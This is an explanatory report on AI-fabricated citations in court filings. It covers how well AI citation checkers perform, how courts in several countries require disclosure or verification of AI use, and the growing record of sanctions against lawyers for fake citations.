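GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which explained over a third of the missed errors that the researchers analysed. It repeated a lookup in 39.7% of its runs. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. However, the agent found more than ten slips in the original briefs that the lawyers had missed.

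### How many warnings are false alarms

If a set of excerpts contains 100 errors, GPT-5's recall of 84.4% means it finds about 84 of them. Its precision of 40.8% means it also raises about 122 false alarms, so nearly three in five of its warnings are wrong. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844), or 0.55.

Liu and her co-authors count flagged passages rather than citations. They treat a flag as correct if the flagged text contains the error or lies inside it, so flagging a whole sentence counts as correct if the sentence contains a wrong page number. One citation can also receive several flags, such as one for its page number and another for its quotation. GPT-5's precision of 40.8% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the citations it flagged were sound.

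The share of false citations matters as well. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are false. Even GPT-5.1, drafting from prompts based on tainted filings, cited a non-existent or misnamed case only 6.57% of the time. Let p be the share of citations that are false, R the recall, and a the share of sound citations that a checker wrongly flags. Then

precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)a)

If we make the simplifying assumption that each flagged passage stands for one citation, a is about 40% for GPT-5 and about 6% for Claude Code. The table applies those rates to 1,000 citations, first with the benchmark's share of errors and then with a 5% share.

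| Checker | False citations in 1,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 246 | 208 | 301 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 42 | 380 | 10% |
| Claude Code | 246 | 155 | 49 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 50 | 31 | 61 | 34% |

Neither model got worse between the two rows. There are simply fewer errors to find and more sound citations to question by mistake.

A checker with a precision of 10% can still be useful to a lawyer. In this example, a lawyer who read only the 422 cases that GPT-5 flagged would find 42 of the 50 errors. Since lawyers are supposed to read every case they cite, they could start with the flagged ones. But a flag doesn't prove that a citation is wrong, because nine in ten flagged citations are sound.

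According to Legal Tech Monitor, Filevine tested its own automated reader on filings from 68 federal matters in which a judge had identified suspect citations in a lawyer's brief. The software checked 2,073 citations, flagged 38.2% for a lawyer's attention, and marked 8.4% as severe, meaning that the brief misdescribed the holding or the citation led to the wrong case or to no case. In one brief, it detected that a lawyer had added the word "first" to a statute's time limit and then used the altered wording to argue that two years of claims were too late.

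Filevine says the software caught the defects that courts had already identified. This is encouraging evidence of recall, but the company ran the test itself and has not published the paper. The article gives no precision figure. Some flags meant only that the software could not retrieve the source, so the 38.2% is not an error rate for the briefs.

### When none of the answers is right

An automated reader can also find support that isn't there. In Demir and Canbaz's test of claims about New York decisions, the seven models accepted 15.4% of the claims that the opinion didn't address, compared with 4.3% of those it contradicted. The models sometimes relied on information from outside the opinion. One claim described an appeal as "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." The opinion mentioned only the section number of the traffic law, but most models accepted the claim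 because that is what the section covers. A lawyer might forgive this mistake, but a model that makes it could also approve a well-known rule attributed to a case that never stated it.

The seven models tended to fail on different claims, and all seven failed on only eight of the 3,396. A second model could therefore catch many of the first model's errors.

In an October 2026 study, Demir measured how much a second model helps. The study's multiple-choice questions about holdings come from CaseHOLD, a set of passages from court opinions. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a wrong one, so the correct answer was "none of these."

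The six generative models, which write their answers as text, chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, at 38%, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Luna, 81% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 86% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. In one question, the court had refused to introduce a remedy that looked better in hindsight, but all six models chose a substituted holding about remedies that a party had pursued too late. These are mostly cheap models, and Demir ran them with little reasoning, so the strongest models might do better.

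He then paired generative models with decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Under his agreement rule, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose it and sends everything else to a person. He tested this on 3,720 questions, again with some right answers missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of them. Requiring its answer to match that of Perplexity's pplx-decider cut the rate to 9.4% and added about 1% to the computing cost.

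But unnecessary reviews, in which a person has to look at a question even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7% of questions. Per 1,000 questions, there were 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more unnecessary reviews, or about one extra review for each wrong citation avoided.

Demir scores this trade-off by letting k stand for how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one wrong citation:

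cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

When k is 1, Gemini alone costs 21.4 per 100 questions and the pair costs 22.1, so adding the second model isn't worthwhile. When k is 5, Gemini alone costs 95.0 and the pair costs 59.7. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research. For a court filing, k is probably well above 5, because a false citation can bring a fine of thousands of dollars, while a review may take a few minutes. When k is 10, the best policy for most pairs sends more than half the questions to a person and cuts wrong citations to about 2% or less.

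The 12.7% also understates the total work because it leaves out questions with no right holding on the list. These make up about 31% of the questions, and in practice someone would still have to find a real authority for them. Since wrong citations account for at most 9.4% of all questions, at least 22% must lack a right holding and end without a citation. With the unnecessary reviews added, a person would have work to do on at least a third of the questions. In ordinary use, that share would depend on how often the right authority was missing.

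Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people who have each read the case. The models in this study were given only the citing passage and the list of holdings, not the cited opinion. They could judge whether a holding fitted the passage, but not whether the court had made it. Two models may also agree because they were trained on the same text. When Demir gave Gemini 3.8 Flash only a case's citation, it picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If a false holding were common enough in training text, both models might learn it and approve it.

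Law firms that can't send client documents to an outside service could run a checker on their own computers. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the probabilities from the decision model Jev. After about 90 minutes of training on one graphics processor, its accuracy was 63.8%, almost exactly the same as Jev's. It also copied Jev's mistakes, so a firm would need to test it before relying on it.

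### Who can get the text

Checking whether an opinion supports a claim requires its text, and access to opinions is unequal. U.S. court rulings are in the public domain, but PACER charges by the page, and Liu and her co-authors report that commercial services routinely bill up to $100 for a search. Free collections have gaps. In their test, 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked page numbers.

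Page numbers are particularly hard to check because many come from commercial publishers' printed volumes. In one test, GPT-5 found a free copy of *Mohawk* and confirmed that it contained both phrases a brief had quoted. But the copy had no page markers, so after 30 steps the agent still couldn't determine whether the phrases were on the cited pages.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attributed GPT-5's low recall on pincites, then 18.2%, to this lack of access. The latest version of the paper reports 52.8%. Either the later agent found page numbers that the earlier one missed, or lack of access was not the only obstacle.

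Large firms can pay for subscriptions and for people to read the cases. A litigator at one of the ten largest firms told Filevine that his firm requires three sign-offs before any filing and makes an associate attest that they checked every citation and holding.

A self-represented litigant can do some of this for free. CourtListener's public web page checks only the first citation in any text pasted into it, as Hicks explains, so checking a whole brief at once requires the version for developers. If CourtListener has the case, the litigant can read it and search for any quoted words. If it doesn't, the litigant usually can't tell whether the case is unreported or invented, and the safest course is to leave it out.

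Finding out whether a later court overruled the case is harder without a subscription. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label. Until the citator is ready, a litigant can search for later opinions that mention the case, but recognising which ones weaken it takes legal knowledge.

CanLII, a non-profit run by Canada's law societies, publishes judgments from every Canadian jurisdiction for free, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII." American courts can't fairly assume that everyone who appears before them can check a case so easily. But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to use its database, so a free checking program can't rely on it.

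Liu and her co-authors want American courts to provide free official copies of all their opinions. This would make a failed lookup much stronger evidence that a citation is fake, and it would give people and programs the same text to check quotations against. If courts also numbered their paragraphs, as English courts do, new pincites would no longer depend on a publisher's page breaks. Older decisions would still need their printed page numbers, and somebody would have to pay to add them. Free copies wouldn't stop a reader from misunderstanding a holding.

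The researchers also suggest that courts screen filings automatically when they arrive, or before. Stanford and Los Angeles County already have AI tools that look for defects in default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant doesn't respond. For citations, a screen that looked up only cases in printed reporters would raise relatively few false alarms. A program that also judged holdings would catch more serious errors, but it would also flag many sound citations. A court that rejected filings just because the program flagged them would most harm people without lawyers, who may have no database in which to find the case and prove the program wrong.

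## Court rules on disclosing AI use and verifying citations

Courts mostly rely on the person who signs a filing to have checked its citations, though they could run their own checks when it arrives. The signer's duty is much older than chatbots, and many courts have added to it since 2023. Disclosure rules require filers to say whether they used AI, and verification rules require them to confirm that their citations exist and are accurate, whatever tools they used.

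### Duties that predate AI

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers filed in civil cases in federal trial courts. By presenting a paper, a lawyer or self-represented litigant certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. A brief built on an invented case fails that test because, as the court noted in *Mata*, a fake opinion is not "existing law." The judge can then impose a penalty, but no more than is needed to deter repetition.

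Rule 11 limits when a judge can impose sanctions. If the other side asks for them, the filer first gets 21 days to withdraw the document. If the judge raises the problem, there is no grace period, but some appeals courts require the judge to find bad faith, not just carelessness. Judge Castel's appeals court is one of them, so he could not have sanctioned Mata's lawyers under Rule 11 merely for trusting a chatbot.

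State rules can be even narrower. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) prints the state's existing rule with the proposed changes marked. The existing text penalises a groundless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone, so a lawyer who sincerely believed that ChatGPT's fabricated citations were real would have a decent defence.

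Lawyers also owe professional duties, including competence and candour, which forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said that these duties "apply no matter the tools attorneys use" (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*) and listed six steps for lawyers who work with AI. But professional duties don't bind self-represented litigants, who account for most of the known false authorities.

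### From standing orders to court rules

In May 2023, a few weeks before Castel's ruling, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order that applied to every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of their filings or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed reporters or a traditional legal database. Other trial judges issued their own orders.

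Later that year the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Starr's, became the first federal appeals court to consider a rule on generative AI. The proposal, as printed in Texas Lawbook, would have required filers to state either that they had used no such program or that a person had reviewed all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis," and approved it.

The court rejected a proposed checkbox rule in 2024, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). Two years later, in *Fletcher*, it disciplined a lawyer without needing such a rule, calling the filing of a brief full of fabricated quotations an abuse of the judicial process. It is unclear whether having to tick a box would have made her check the quotations.

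Individual trial courts set their own rules. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by an advisory body on the civil courts of England and Wales, collects several examples. Since September 2024, the Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, has required any brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, under a separate heading. The judge may then ask which parts the AI wrote. In May 2025, José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, issued a much more demanding order. Lawyers and self-represented litigants who use generative AI must disclose it, identify the passages it produced, name the tool and explain how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation.

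Arteaga's order is one of the individual judges' orders that may have made Google's imaginary statewide Pennsylvania rule somewhat plausible. It also combines disclosure with verification, but requires both only from people who used AI. Similarly, New South Wales requires written submissions whose author used AI to say that the author verified that all the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. eDiscovery Today's *States Are Requiring Lawyers to Verify* (2026) reports that Connecticut's proposed rule would require lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify authorities "produced by generative A.I."

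That condition can exempt people who copy fabricated citations from other sources. Munoz got *Marriage of Twigg* from a Reddit article, and as far as she knew no AI was involved. She would have had nothing to disclose and, under a rule like Connecticut's, arguably nothing to verify. The same is true of a lawyer who copies a fake citation from an opponent's brief or a signed order. A rule that applies to every citation covers all these cases, and the court doesn't have to hear arguments about where the fake came from.

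### The main rules and proposals

This table compares five texts covering people who submit documents to a court. The Texas and California entries are proposals.

| Text | Who must comply | What the filer must say or do | Does it cover holdings? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 2.515 | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Represent that cited authorities exist and are "accurately cited" | Unclear | Anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case |
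| Texas, Rule 13 (proposed) | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Represent that they checked the filing and that citations, quotations and holdings are "not fabricated" | Yes, if fabricated | Much the same, with lighter penalties first |
| California, comment on candour (proposed) | Lawyers | Verify authorities before submitting them | Yes | Professional discipline |
| England, existing professional duties | Barristers and solicitors | Not mislead the court; no general AI declaration | Yes | Anything from a public rebuke to referral to the police |
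| Canada, Federal Court notice | Lawyers, parties and interveners | Declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph | No | None in the declaration clause |

Florida has gone furthest in rejecting disclosure. Several of its local courts had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, each in its own terms. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced those orders on June 15 with one statewide representation that every signer makes by filing. A companion order forbids local courts to impose their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, but they may still warn people about AI and the penalties for inaccurate filings.

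A Florida signer vouches for the general merits of a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief." The new clause on authorities has no such qualification, so a signer who honestly believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation. The court must give the signer notice and a hearing before imposing a sanction, and it can consider honest belief then, but the clause does not require it to.

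The Texas proposal, published on June 26, 2026, is gentler on penalties. Courts would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate. Before striking a filing, dismissing a case or holding someone in contempt, they would have to try lesser measures or explain why those would not work. But the proposal would drop the requirement for sanctions that a groundless filing be in bad faith or meant to harass. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, but the orders listed by the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) through September 22 do not include a final version.

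Under Texas's wording, a signer would represent that holdings are not fabricated. According to an official comment, the rule does not govern disputes about how to interpret or apply real cases. This protects lawyers who argue for a bold reading of a precedent, but it leaves judges to decide when a bad reading amounts to fabrication.

California has separate measures for courts and for lawyers. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) created Rule 10.430, which applies to courts, not filers. Hill (2025), in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, explains that any court that doesn't ban generative AI had to adopt a policy on it by December 15, 2025. The policy must cover court staff's use of generative AI for any purpose and judges' use of it for work other than deciding cases. Staff include contractors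 and volunteers, so an unpaid intern like the one who used ChatGPT in Neals's federal chambers would count as staff in a California state court.

The California Supreme Court asked the State Bar in August 2025 to consider writing its AI guidance into lawyers' ethics rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the rule on candour requiring lawyers to verify that each authority they submit exists, is accurate, and isn't "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context." That is the broadest language on holdings in any of these texts. Other proposed comments would require managers to make reasonable efforts to set AI policies for their firms, and would extend lawyers' supervision of assistants to the assistants' use of AI. A second round of public comment on the proposals closed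 on August 6, 2026.

Local courts in California can go further. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules* require anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to check the filing for hallucinated output and take reasonable steps to correct it. They require disclosure of AI use only for ex parte material, which a party submits without the usual notice to the other side. Disclosure is sensible there because an opponent may have little or no chance to catch a fabricated citation before the judge acts on it.

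England relies on existing professional duties. Barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court or put forward arguments that are not properly arguable. The *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025 set out what a court can do when a lawyer presents false material. The court can publicly rebuke the lawyer, order them to pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings.

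The Civil Justice Council then considered whether to add rules on AI. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, its working group decided in October 2026 not to require a general AI declaration in lawyers' written arguments or to make lawyers name their AI tools. The interim report had proposed that written arguments need only name the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them. The group did recommend a practice direction, a supplement to the court rules, to bring together the existing duties and penalties. The committee that writes the civil court rules would have to draft it.

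The group wants declarations for evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Ordinary witnesses would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses would explain any such use in enough detail for the other side to test it. Treating evidence differently from citations makes sense because anyone with access to the law reports can check a citation, whatever tool produced it, but there is no comparable record of what a witness remembers.

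Canada's Federal Court, which hears matters such as immigration and patent disputes, first published its notice on AI use in December 2023 (Pharma in Brief, *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings*, 2024) and revised it the following May. The current version (Federal Court, 2024) requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document that contains AI-generated content. The declaration may cover the whole document or only identified paragraphs. Filers must also consider a set of principles on using AI, but the declaration does not show whether anyone checked the citations.

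### *Varghese* and *Blackwell* under each rule

A brief might cite the invented *Varghese* decision and also claim that *Blackwell v. Eskin* requires defamation plaintiffs to show the precise content and origin of the defamatory words. *Blackwell* is a real case, but it doesn't address that question.

Under the Northern District of Texas's rule, the filer would have to disclose the use of generative AI on the brief's first page. The disclosure would be accurate and might prompt the other side to look up both cases, but it would not identify either citation as suspect. The rule also depends on the signing lawyer knowing how a colleague did the research. LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief without reading the cases, so he might not have known there was any AI use to disclose.

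Florida's rule covers *Varghese* well, because the signer has represented that the case exists and it doesn't. Schwartz's guess that the decision might be unpublished would be no defense, since the signer must represent that the authority exists, not that it might. *Blackwell* is harder because the case exists, and its name, volume and page can all be right. The phrase "accurately cited" could cover only the citation or also the proposition attached to it. The Florida court's explanation mentions fabricated authorities but not misread ones. A judge could probably still use the older clause requiring "good grounds" for the document, but that clause is qualified by the signer's knowledge and belief.

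The Texas proposal would cover both. *Varghese* is a fabricated citation, and the supposed requirement can fairly be called a fabricated holding because *Blackwell* never discusses the question. If the court had discussed the question in passing and the lawyer had overstated what it said, the comment about interpretation might protect the lawyer. California's proposal would also cover that overstatement, because it includes authorities that a lawyer misstates or takes out of context. The drawback is more argument about whether a reading is wrong or merely aggressive.

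Checking holdings matters because errors increasingly involve misstatements of real cases. The Fifth Circuit observed in *Fletcher* that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. A rule that only requires checking that a case exists would miss these errors, which appear in about two fifths of the matters in the tracker that Demir cites.

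Whichever of these texts applies, a person still has to look for *Varghese* and read *Blackwell* to detect the errors. The rule works as intended if the filer does this before signing. Otherwise, the errors are as hard for the judge to find as before, although a clear rule makes it easier to punish the filer afterwards.

### The case for disclosure, and what happened in Canada

People who favour disclosure expect that writing the declaration will remind filers to check their citations, and that reading it will show the judge and the other side which documents need a closer look. The second purpose is explicit in the Canadian notice, where the declaration is meant to notify the court and the parties "so that they can govern themselves accordingly."

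The Federal Court's notice is mandatory, but the court called compliance almost non-existent. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, told Law360 Canada that the court had asked for declarations and "unfortunately, we haven't had that many" (*Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). The court's judges made a YouTube video about the problem.

A small number of declarations could also mean that few litigants used AI, which the court plainly doesn't believe, or that many thought their use didn't count. The second explanation is plausible because the duty depends on whether AI "created or generated" content, and a lawyer who asked a chatbot for cases but wrote the argument personally might think the duty didn't apply.

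How well declarations help judges find false authorities depends on compliance. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings, 300 of them contain AI-generated text, and 30 of those 300 contain a false authority. If every AI user made a declaration, a judge could find all 30 by checking 300 filings. If only one AI user in 20 did, the judge would check 15 filings and find one or two of the 30. The judge might find fewer, since people careful enough to obey the notice are probably more likely to check their citations.

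Perfect compliance would not help for long either. As AI use spreads, more filings would carry a declaration, and once 900 of the 1,000 did, a judge would learn almost nothing from it.

Fear that the court will think less of a document may discourage filers from declaring AI use. *Humans Update Federal Court Practice Notice Regarding Use of AI* (Karamat, 2024) explains that the 2024 update tried to address this by saying that the court will not think worse of a document just because it carries a declaration. A judge can keep that promise and still check declared filings more closely, in which case filers who declare AI use face scrutiny that those who stay silent avoid.

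The update also covers lawyers who take over a case. They must make their best efforts to find out whether AI contributed to earlier filings, and declare any filings they believe may contain AI-generated text. A lawyer who takes over from a self-represented litigant may have to guess from the prose. Looking up the citations in the old filings would be quicker and more useful.

### Objections to rules about AI

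Many lawyers think the existing duties are enough. Lucian Pera, a Memphis lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *Best Judgment*, says the consensus among ethics specialists is that "the rules are just fine, thank you very much." The Bar Council's *Barristers' professional standards are robust enough for AI use* (2026) takes the same position. A columnist for the NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal to see Florida's requirement in print and suggested it should go without saying.

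This is mostly right as a description of what lawyers owe the court. But Texas's existing Rule 13 and the bad-faith requirement in Castel's circuit leave gaps, and if a state's self-represented litigants have no clear duty to verify citations, writing one down helps. A specific instruction is also easier for a non-lawyer to follow than "reasonable inquiry."

Others accept a verification duty but object to singling out AI. The legal research company Midpage told the State Bar of California that it supported the proposed comment on verifying authorities, but not its closing words, "generated or assisted by artificial intelligence." It argued that comments are difficult to amend once adopted and should not refer to particular technologies. The argument is good because the duty in the first part of the comment already covers every citation, though Midpage sells an AI research tool and so has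 an interest in keeping AI out of the wording.

The strongest objection to disclosure is that people increasingly can't tell whether they have used AI. The Civil Justice Council wrote that this was becoming difficult as AI became part of ordinary legal tools, and its working group disagreed about whether AI-assisted legal research software should count. Forey, the barrister in *Ayinde*, said she might have used AI unknowingly through search summaries. Demir mentions an October 2026 case in which the author of several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Many lawyers would describe using that tool as using Westlaw rather than using AI.

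Definitions of generative AI don't settle which tools a rule covers. California's Rule 10.430 defines it as a system that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce new content in response to a user's input. Read literally, that includes a grammar checker that rewrites a sentence. The Civil Justice Council would exclude spelling, grammar, transcription and formatting tools. That is reasonable, but lawyers would still have to decide when improving a sentence becomes generating one. The council also worried that declarations would lead to more questions for the court and more delay.

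Honest filers bear most of the burden of disclosure rules. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, the Canadian lawyer Sookman saw no cogent reason for a declaration when a person has properly verified the content. A declaration adds nothing the court needs to know about correct citations, and a filer who submits incorrect ones has breached an older duty whether or not they declared AI use.

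The council did not require lawyers to name their tools, because naming a tool might suggest that it shared responsibility for the content. A lawyer facing sanctions could also point to a line in the brief naming a respected research service as an excuse.

### Litigants without lawyers

Disclosure may be more useful when the filer has no lawyer, because a judge can't hold a layperson to a lawyer's professional duties or expect them to recognise a fake case. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council thought that a declaration would at least alert the court to possible errors in such a filing, although litigants might ignore the requirement. It reached no conclusion because its terms of reference covered only lawyers and, later, expert witnesses.

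An approach built on professional regulation left out most of the known problem, which involves people without lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 British entries to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. The split is rough because the collection includes suspected cases and the first category includes lawyers who represented themselves. According to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026), the working group's final report asked the council to take up the question urgently.

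October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales says that when a self-represented litigant seems to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask about it, ask what checks the person made, and explain that the person is responsible for what they file. Singapore's courts don't require people to declare AI use in advance, but may ask any court user to confirm that they followed the court's guidance. Asking only when something looks wrong avoids routine declarations, but it depends on the judge noticing the problem.

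Florida and Texas attach the duty to the signature, so it also covers self-represented litigants. This is simpler, but the two states would treat an honest mistake differently. A Florida litigant who can't tell whether a Westlaw number belongs to a real case has to leave out the citation or risk a penalty that could include losing their own case. Under the Texas proposal, the judge would presume good faith and consider lighter penalties first. Since many self-represented litigants can't afford a legal database, the Texas approach seems fairer and gives up little deterrence.

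### How to tell whether a rule works

Case totals can't show whether court rules prevent AI errors. The tracker that Demir cites includes 1,264 matters from 2026, more than half of its total, at a time when courts were adopting more rules. But more people were also using AI, and judges and opponents were getting better at spotting its mistakes, so the rules might have prevented many errors or none.

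Comparing courts with and without a rule can be misleading, because courts that have already had fake citations are more likely to adopt a rule. A disclosure rule may also prompt people to look for fakes, so an effective rule could increase the number on record and make the court appear worse.

Florida offers a better opportunity to test these rules. On June 15, 2026, the same representation took effect in every state court. It replaced disclosure orders in some local circuits, while other circuits had no order to replace. Researchers could draw random samples of filings from both groups before and after that date and look up every printed-reporter citation in them. If fake citations fell in the circuits that had no order before, the verification rule probably helped. If they rose in the circuits that lost their disclosure orders, relative to the rest, those orders had probably been preventing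 some. Sampling filings directly would avoid relying on the errors that somebody happened to catch.

### Text that no court rule reaches

All of these rules apply only where there is a court document and someone responsible for it. They would cover Munoz's use of *Twigg* in her sworn declaration. Whether they also cover a proposed order that a lawyer drafts for the judge depends on their wording. They don't cover the Reddit article that *Twigg* came from, the vendor's blog post about Pennsylvania's supposed disclosure rule, a law firm's practice notes, or internal documents such as the English prosecutor's record citing *R v J*.

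California's proposals reach slightly further. A comment to the competence rule would make lawyers verify authorities that they cite "to a client or to other parties." This would cover Bonar's letter to the opposing lawyer, which cited *Twigg* well before the case appeared in a court order. It might also cover a newsletter that a firm sends to its clients, though the comment doesn't mention newsletters. It would not cover a blogger who isn't a lawyer, though search engines and AI developers collect text from blogs as well as newsletters.

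## What the record of sanctions shows

Until someone checks a random sample of filings, most of the evidence on court rules and penalties will come from cases in which a court caught someone. The number of these cases rose steeply through 2025 and fell during 2026, while the heaviest penalties grew from a $5,000 fine to suspensions, dismissed claims and orders to pay more than $90,000 in the other side's legal fees. The timing fits poorly with the idea that the penalties caused the fall, and other explanations are at least as good.

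### What Charlotin counts

Courts and journalists often take their figures from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He started it in April 2025 after realising how little data there was on hallucinations, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin includes a decision in his list if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on material AI had invented. He also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged, which he describes as a judgment call. He leaves out accusations that no court endorsed. He doesn't try to count every false citation, so the list omits fake cases that lawyers quietly withdraw or that nobody notices.

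Each entry is one decision, however many false authorities it involves. The single entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases and seven misrepresented ones. A few entries involve no false authority. In April 2023, for example, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get. The legal technology company Vaquill AI (2026) reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on October 10 (68%) were American. Much of that share is probably due to easier access to records, so it doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

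### The rise and the fall

The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in late May 2025, and Charlotin had counted 212 by mid-July and 712 by the end of December. Some of this growth came from adding old decisions to a new database. But UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) also found a steep rise, from 367 federal cases in all of 2025 to more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, about 2.4 times the 2025 monthly rate.

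By November 23, 2026, Charlotin's total had reached 2,334. Robert gives his figures for each quarter of the year, from which the daily rates follow:

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October 1 to November 23 | 117 | 2.2 |

The third quarter has 19% fewer cases than the first. The last row covers only 54 of the fourth quarter's 92 days. At the same pace, the full quarter would have about 199 cases, but the final count will probably be higher because many decisions reach the database late. Between the end of December and November 23, Charlotin added 1,622 cases, of which 1,390 belong to the 2026 quarters. The other 232 must be older decisions that he found later, and they raised the count for earlier years by a third.

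Late additions could also shrink the gap between the first and third quarters, but probably won't close it. The third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first. The database already listed 1,264 cases from 2026 when Demir took the figures for his October paper, and it now lists 1,273 from the first three quarters. His figure may include some October decisions, but even so, late additions seem to have become rare.

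These are also the dates of decisions, which can come long after the filing. Castel sanctioned Mata's lawyers less than four months after their brief, but in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, the lawyers filed a faulty brief in January 2026 and the court did not settle the penalty until November. The third-quarter figure therefore includes many decisions on filings from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

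Many accounts still describe a growing problem. In February, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better," which was a fair reading at the time. The law firm Steptoe called the count "still climbing" in June, and Demir wrote in October that the cases "keep growing." A running total cannot go down, so anyone who looked only at that total would have missed the fall.

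### How the penalties grew

The table lists some of the best-known American sanctions and one severe recent case.

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023) | Cited invented cases and stood by them | $5,000 fine, letters to the client and judges | Bad faith |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Filed AI-generated citations without checking them | Removal from the case | "Recklessness in the extreme" |
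| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) | Filed a brief with 21 fabricated quotations | $10,000 fine | Fake citations burden the court and taxpayers |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026) | Made over two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact, then refused to explain them | $15,000 fine each, the other side's legal fees on appeal, double costs | Smaller fines had not worked, and the lawyers defied the court |
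| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (March 2026) | Filed fake authorities and broke other court rules | Claims dismissed for good, $15,500 sanction, over $94,000 in legal fees | Repeated violations |
| *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026) | Filed fake cases and false quotations, then denied using AI | $2,500 fine each, six-month suspension from the Ninth Circuit | Repeated lack of candour |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026) | Filed invented citations on both sides | All four lawyers removed, $8,000 in fines, two lawyers barred from the district for two years | "Blindly relying on technology" |
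| A federal case in New York (October 2026) | Filed false AI-generated citations | Nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them, after a sanction that ended the case | He gave them the "runaround" over payment |

In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two Tennessee lawyers were appealing rulings in lawsuits over a 2022 fireworks show. The court asked them for copies of every authority they had cited and an explanation of how they had checked them. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Judge Bush (2026) set each lawyer's fine at $15,000, partly because the misconduct ran through three appeals and smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate." LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations.

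One of the fake cases in *Whiting* was *Berg v. Knox County*, supposedly a Sixth Circuit decision. Its Westlaw number did not match any decision, and the only source on Westlaw that cited the case was the lawyers' own briefing. Westlaw stores briefs as well as opinions, so a careless searcher could have taken that briefing as evidence that the case existed.

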